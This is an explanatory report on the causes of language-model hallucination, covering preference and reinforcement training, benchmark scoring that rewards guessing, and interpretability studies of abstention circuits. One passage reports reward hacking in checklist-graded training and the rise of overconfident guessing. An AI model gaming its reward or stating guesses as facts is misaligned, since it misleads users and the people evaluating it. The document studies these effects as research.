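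Given two identical copies of an answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a rating of 7 to 10 over the one with a rating of 0 to 3, even when the answer was the worse of a pair. When the better answer in a pair had a low rating and the worse one had a high rating, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without ratings.

After preference learning, assistants gave confidence ratings mostly near the top of the scale, while their ratings before that stage were more varied. Leng and colleagues conclude that standard preference training made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B answering directly, calibration error fell on four of six tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it fell from 0.208 to 0.173 as accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If a model is nearly always highly confident, getting more answers right is enough to improve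 its calibration.

A better test of the reward model's role is to change it and keep the training prompts the same. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. Calibration error on CommonsenseQA was 0.121 after training with this reward model, compared with 0.222 with the original, and accuracy was about 77% both times. The reward model's bias was therefore at least partly responsible for the miscalibration. Assistants rarely give explicit ratings unless asked, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about confident wording in ordinary answers.

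### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both models hallucinated more than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts about people. All three models reason in writing before they answer. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions asked.

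| Model | Correct | Wrong | Attempted | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims than o1, both correct and false. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This is roughly what we would expect if o1 abstained on the questions it was least likely to get right and o3 answered them, so o3's higher share of wrong answers does not show that it has less knowledge.

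o4-mini gave more wrong answers than o1 but also fewer right ones, so attempting more questions cannot fully explain its results. OpenAI attributed this to o4-mini's smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world. Because o1 is also a reasoning model, none of these figures isolates the effect of training a model to reason.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by testing four small open models before and after training on about 40,000 maths problems. Every training problem had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward. The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest, without being told where the numbers start. A trained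 model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, one of which contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and ended below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" counted as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words would have counted as guessing. But the models had been prompted to use that phrase, and replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored most refusals in three of the four models, which suggests that the reward caused the drop.

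*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

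Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The drop occurred even on maths and science questions, which they had trained on. Both had learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so this kind of training can have the effect as well as reinforcement learning. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

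Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models released after each stage of post-training, and found that the effect on guessing varied by stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, and reinforcement learning then reduced it. The main exception was questions with missing context. Abstention on these dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few of them.

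Every definite answer to an unanswerable question is unsupported, so these two studies measure how readily models answer. They cannot show whether a larger share of a model's answers to ordinary questions is wrong.

### Reasoning models since late 2025

Later tests still find the effect, mostly in open models of moderate size. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models abstained more often when asked whether something exists, but did much worse on the other types of prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found a similar problem when models call software tools. Turning on the "thinking" mode of two Qwen3 models made them hallucinate more in these tasks, without any further training.

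Longer reasoning has had mixed results. In AbstentionBench, letting the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. In PhantomBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, but it often ran past the length limit at the higher levels, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

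It is less clear whether reasoning raises the share of wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), thinking led Qwen3-8B to correct 11.74% of the answers it had got wrong without thinking, but also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a dispute over the effect of complete post-training. One study it covers found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together reduce hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it.

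*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) identified one way reinforcement learning could teach a model falsehoods. The reward depends only on the final answer, but it makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. If a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and then answers the question correctly, training reinforces the statement about Arizona along with the answer.

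Researchers trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had become more likely to pick those statements. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. In the experiment that checked for retractions, the model was just as likely to retain a false statement it had taken back as one it had not. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about those matters.

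This kind of training still improved accuracy on new questions, so a model can give more correct answers while also learning some of its own mistakes. But picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that their figures do not measure how often a model would state these falsehoods in an open-ended answer.

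## Do tests that count only correct answers reward guessing?

Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing, as does reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever the model believes about the question. Because the list of plausible responses is finite and at least one response other than an abstention must be correct, at least one such response has a chance above zero of being right, and giving it earns more on average than abstaining.

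The advantage of guessing is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where even a model with no information about the answer gains by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on an open question, a guess helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

This scoring can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the test, because developers use test scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose two versions of an assistant have learned the same facts, but one abstains when its confidence is low and the other guesses. The one that guesses will have higher accuracy, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will release it. A technique that reduces hallucination by making a model abstain more often will likewise appear to make the model worse.

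### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine give no credit for abstaining.

| How the benchmark scores an answer | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
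| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks or software tests | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, which can include hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

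Humanity's Last Exam has a second measure, calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the leaderboards leave out some tests that reward abstention. One is BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. But the ten include many of the tests that OpenAI and Google cite when they release models.

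Using a language model as the grader does not remove the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to such graders and to reward models, which can favour long and confident answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined training in which a language model grades answers against a checklist. Items that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the checklists' total weight, while items that rewarded it for avoiding something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain" items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, though the analysis does not establish that the checklists caused this.

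### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models only the questions, then repeated the test with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Prompt | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
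| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than the newer model but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same two models differ somewhat but show the same pattern. In those, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong.

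The instruction to guess reversed the order. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were correct. This is enough to raise its accuracy, but a user who relied on those guesses would be misled about nine times in ten.

The comparison also shows a limit of the argument, which is that developers can resist the pressure from accuracy scores to favour guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and had lower accuracy than an older model.

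### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer while keeping 1 point for a correct one and 0 for an abstention. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the confidence threshold above which it pays to answer. The table gives the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested, along with the expected score for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

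| Error penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. Let t be the threshold L/(1 + L), and award 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the two schemes rank models identically. Kalai and colleagues used partial credit in their experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

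Penalizing wrong answers is not a new idea. Kalai and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues add the step of telling the model how the test will score it. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if it does not. For a penalty of 1, the prompt would explain that a wrong answer loses a point and that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

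They give two reasons for stating the penalty in the prompt. First, the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess which kind of situation it is being tested for. Second, if the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always correct, because a cautious model will score higher when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to each case.

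OpenAI's preprint calls this ability "behavioral calibration". Researchers can check it without asking the model for a percentage. They raise the stated threshold and see whether the model makes fewer errors while still answering the questions it is likely to get right.

Kalai and colleagues want to put open rubrics into existing benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little effect. Abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that counts only correct answers, which would outweigh the reward from one new test. The preprint contrasts this with the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

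### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to find out whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. They used a simple mitigation in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first is the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer is "I don't know".

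Each cell below gives the average score without the mitigation, then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
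| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, that share fell from about 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by 7 points. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but the model would score lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

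The second column shows that a penalty of 1 is enough to make the mitigation worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the mitigation, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

Stating the penalty in the prompt also changed the order of the models. Under the closed rubric with a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 because it abstained on about a third of the questions by default. With the penalty in the prompt, Grok 4 scored higher, 0.22 to 0.14. Scores under a hidden penalty therefore partly reflect how cautious a model is by default, while stating the penalty tests whether the model can adjust. All four models ran on default settings, so the experiment is not a careful ranking of them.

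The mitigation in the third column is a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test, so the small accuracy gains in this column do not show that stating the rule makes the original mitigation good for accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct, even though the prompt made it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose in all cases but one, but the models still abstained far too little.

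The article's main table does not give the scores at these penalties, but the closed-rubric scores can be calculated from the figures above. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to the experiment's code, explains that the researchers collected the closed-rubric answers once and rescored them at each penalty. Without the mitigation, GPT-5's calculated score is about −0.8 for a penalty of 3 and −3.5 for a penalty of 9. With the mitigation, it is about 0 and −0.8. Two answers that agree can both be wrong, so agreement alone does not justify an answer when errors are heavily penalized. The guide lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so there is some doubt about which version the researchers tested.

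### Would better scoring reduce hallucination?

The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model on open rubrics, so they do not show that such a model would make fewer false statements in ordinary use. Separate research examines training models with rewards for abstention.

An open-rubric test states how sure the model should be before it answers, but users rarely do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this as an advantage of closed rubrics. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. GPT-5-mini's results show that a model can be cautious by default and guess on request, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that default.

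The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 preprint, questions whether models can recognise everything they don't know. Its example changes an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon, who is the boy's mother, says "he is my son". In the changed version the mother dies, so the surgeon can be the father, but models that have seen the original many times may still treat it as a trick question. A penalty for wrong answers would not make a model abstain here if it was confident in its answer.

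OpenAI argues in its post on the preprint that recognizing when it can't answer a question can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily say so when asked a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. The riddle is closer to the second case, and the negative scores at high penalties suggest that such cases are common. Changing the scoring can stop rewarding guesses that a model has reason to doubt, but it can't by itself make the model better at recognizing which guesses those are.

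High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. If every error made the test mark a correct answer wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score 0.94 with no penalty but only 0.35 with a penalty of 9. Benchmarks would need more reliable answer keys before large penalties made sense.

The commentary also questions why AI companies, which compete on benchmark scores, would adopt a scoring system that exposes the flaws in their products. One reader called the preprint "a giant cope" that blames the tests for a fault in the technology. That is unfair because, under the preprint's theory, pretraining produces errors before anyone tests the model. But developers choose which scores to advertise, so they can't treat the leaderboards as outside their control.

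### Who penalises errors now

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Scoring by accuracy alone conflicts with this ranking because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score. But the ranking is consistent with any penalty for wrong answers, however small, so it does not determine whether a model should answer when it is 30% sure or only when it is 95% sure.

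Anthropic went further and used a net score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is the same as a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this score better than accuracy but think the threshold is too low for some uses.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a company's documents. It applies a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. It cites Kalai and colleagues for the threshold but does not tell the products the scoring rule, in order to measure how they behave as sold. This closed-rubric design is reasonable for a buyer, who will get the default behaviour, but it also builds one view of how serious errors are into the ranking.

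Other tests still encourage guessing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, says the ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and not attempt those it is unsure of, but developers often report only its accuracy. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a revised version of the test, describes a prompt that tells models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. This is in effect an open rubric with L = 0. It makes accuracy a fairer measure of what models know, since models no longer lose points for being cautious, but it can't show whether a model would abstain when it should. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four benchmarks used to compare models and found that none of them rewarded abstaining.

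## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer?

A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing only if something inside the model distinguishes guesses from answers it has learned. Researchers have looked for that difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model keeps a long list of these numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to the values in that list. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while sublayers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

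A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across many of the numbers. Each pattern, called a feature, appears when the text involves a particular concept. To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few patterns chosen from a large set. To test whether a feature causes a behaviour or only accompanies it, they strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

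### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2 and 9 billion adjustable weights), for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

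They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting unknown names was

(share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

and its score for known names was the reverse. To find features that worked for all four kinds of name, they chose those whose worst score across the four was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist, and on "Turquoise Submarine", a song the Beatles never wrote.

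These features came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction that the base model already made.

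The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature reduced that attention even for known names. But the model made poor use of the distinction when asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, leaning towards "yes" even for unknown names.

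### Refusal as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they identified which features contributed to the next token, then changed those features in the original model to check the result.

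One prompt was about Michael Batkin, apparently an invented person. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model behaved like a base model and completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When it was acting as an assistant, its response was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. The tracing attributed the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so the model refuses by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens the group's activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known name and a known answer suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

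This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model declined to answer. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features.

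| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" features strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" features strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" features strongly suppressed | Eventually refuses |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" features suppressed | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
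| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Does not refuse |

The last result did not fit the account. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the tracing captured only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they chose their examples from the successes. The copy also reuses the original model's attention patterns, which the method leaves unexplained. The experiments are good evidence that mistaken familiarity causes some hallucinations, but they don't measure how many.

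### The commit-abstain circuit

A question can be unanswerable even if every name in it is familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how ten chat models handle such questions. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The three datasets mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have no known answer, come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or lack a document needed for one step in reaching the answer.

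Before the model writes anything, its next-token scores already indicate whether it will answer. The researchers defined a margin:

Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

A positive margin favours answering, and the sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so they partly distinguished these from answerable ones. But on average the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the 9B Qwen model to 41% in the 4B Gemma model.

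To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP. They trained only the gates, rewarding a higher margin on answerable questions and a lower one on unanswerable questions. In one run they also pushed all the gates to close, and in another they pushed them all to open. They labelled a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open in the first run, and "abstention-promoting" if it stayed closed in the second. Between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's parts met one of these criteria. The commitment-promoting parts were more concentrated in earlier layers, while many of the abstention-promoting parts were near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model builds up a preference for answering, which a later correction often fails to overturn.

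The labels can mislead, because training keeps a gate open if the part pushes the model towards answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a part may also help the model abstain when it should. Removing the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite effect to the one their label suggests, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way.

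Strengthening the parts up to threefold did have the expected effects. The table compares this with a small classifier that reads the circuit's activity and decides whether the model should answer.

| Method | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |
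| Classifier decides | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

The 24.5% figure is calculated from the classifier's reported accuracy. It assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with the figures for the unchanged models. Strengthening the parts that promote abstention led the models to answer fewer unanswerable questions, but to decline about as many more answerable ones. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, but most of that gain came from declining fewer answerable questions.

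The same classifier averaged only 69.4% when it was given an equal number of parts from outside the circuit, so the circuit contains useful information. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's ordinary activations, averaged 79.2%. Knowing the circuit's location added only about two points.

As in the two earlier accounts, models often contain a signal against answering but answer anyway, though the order of events differs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is on from the start and recognition switches it off, while in these ten models the push to answer comes first and abstention is a late correction. The kind of question may explain part of this difference, because a model can recognise a name early but has to compare a passage with the question before it can detect that the answer is missing. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit does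 not cover the Karpathy error.

None of the three studies shows whether the largest current models work this way. Researchers need a model's weights for these experiments, so most use small open models. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, so the effects may not extend to larger models. But Nguyen and colleagues found circuits in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where their classifier improved decisions by 6.3 points on average.

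### Errors despite knowledge

Models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each general-knowledge question six times, and counted a question as known only if all six answers were right. When they asked the known questions again with different introductions, between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, questions and introduction.

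Harmless introductions had this effect too. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The wording may not be the only cause, because the original prompts contained three worked examples and the new ones contained only one. Either way, the model has the fact but doesn't produce it in response to a particular prompt.

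Models make some of these errors with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions fell on the confident side of the threshold.

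If a model answers 5% of known questions incorrectly and a fifth of those errors are confident, the problem affects 1% of known questions. But the errors do not look random. For Llama on one set of questions, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B did no better than the 9B version.

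A model that abstains when its confidence is low will still make these errors. Refusing by default unless the model recognizes the subject would not prevent them either, because the model does recognize the subject and even has the right answer.

### False claims that support an earlier error

A model sometimes makes a false claim because of the text it has just written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given US state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began over 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards.

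GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Checking whether a number like this is prime takes more steps than the model can perform before writing the first word of its answer, so that word is partly a guess. The explanation then has to fit that guess. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly attributes this snowballing of errors to earlier false statements, which strengthen the model's association with the false answer.

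When Zhang and colleagues asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. All of these claims were false, so a general tendency to say "no" could have inflated both figures. Still, a count of false claims in an answer can overstate how many facts the model lacks, because several may follow from one mistake.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Errors still snowballed in the remaining wrong answers. In one, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city that had only two, then made up the third. The models tested are now outdated, and current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. This removes the early "yes" or "no", but a false step in the reasoning can still cause errors in later steps.

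### Changing activations while the model runs

Researchers have tried to use such findings to correct a model without retraining it. In inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, they identify the attention heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, then push that activity in the direction associated with truth. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used a version of this on 48 heads:

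new activation = old activation + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

The number α sets the strength of the push. On one set of trivia questions, the push corrected 13–21% of errors where the model had the knowledge, but only 5–7% where the model had failed all six earlier attempts. This is consistent with the idea that steering can bring out a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one. These figures cover only questions the model had got wrong, so they do not show how many right answers the same push would spoil. The researchers computed a separate push for each kind of error, and a deployed system could do this only if it could tell the kinds of error apart in advance.

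DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues also introduced in 2023, compares layers instead. It converts the activations of an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and favours tokens whose probability has risen by the final layer:

score = log p(final layer) − log p(earlier layer)

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. An earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would favour "Sydney". DoLa would choose "Canberra" because its probability rose eightfold between the two layers, while that of "Sydney" rose by half. The method assumes that factual knowledge has more influence in later layers, so it cannot help if the model lacks the fact, or if the later layers raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the right one.

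Steering the entity features affects whether the model answers, rather than which answer it gives. The Gemma experiments showed that steering strong enough to stop nearly all answers about unknown names can also block answers about known ones.

As part of their comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested steering on more recent models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They used MERA, which steers activations and abstains according to a calibrated threshold. The choice between answering and abstaining was right 60.7% of the time on average with MERA, and 69.2% of the time with the models' own margins.

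## How is recall of facts tested, and how do current models score?

A closed-book test gives the model a few thousand short questions and no documents or search engine. Each question has one reference answer. A second model, the grader, compares each response with the reference and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

If the question is "On what date was Albert Einstein born?" and the reference answer is 14 March 1879, the grader should mark "14 March 1879" correct, "14 April 1879" incorrect and "I don't know" not attempted. The test writer has to avoid questions such as "Where did Einstein live?", which has several right answers, and "How old is the president of France?", whose answer changes. A response such as "March 1879" fits none of the three labels well because it is true but incomplete, so some tests add a fourth label for partial answers.

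### Several error figures from the same answers

Two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 40% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong share of attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 33% | 20% |
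| Wrong share of non-correct responses | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 75% | 17% |
| Net score | right − wrong | 30 | 30 |

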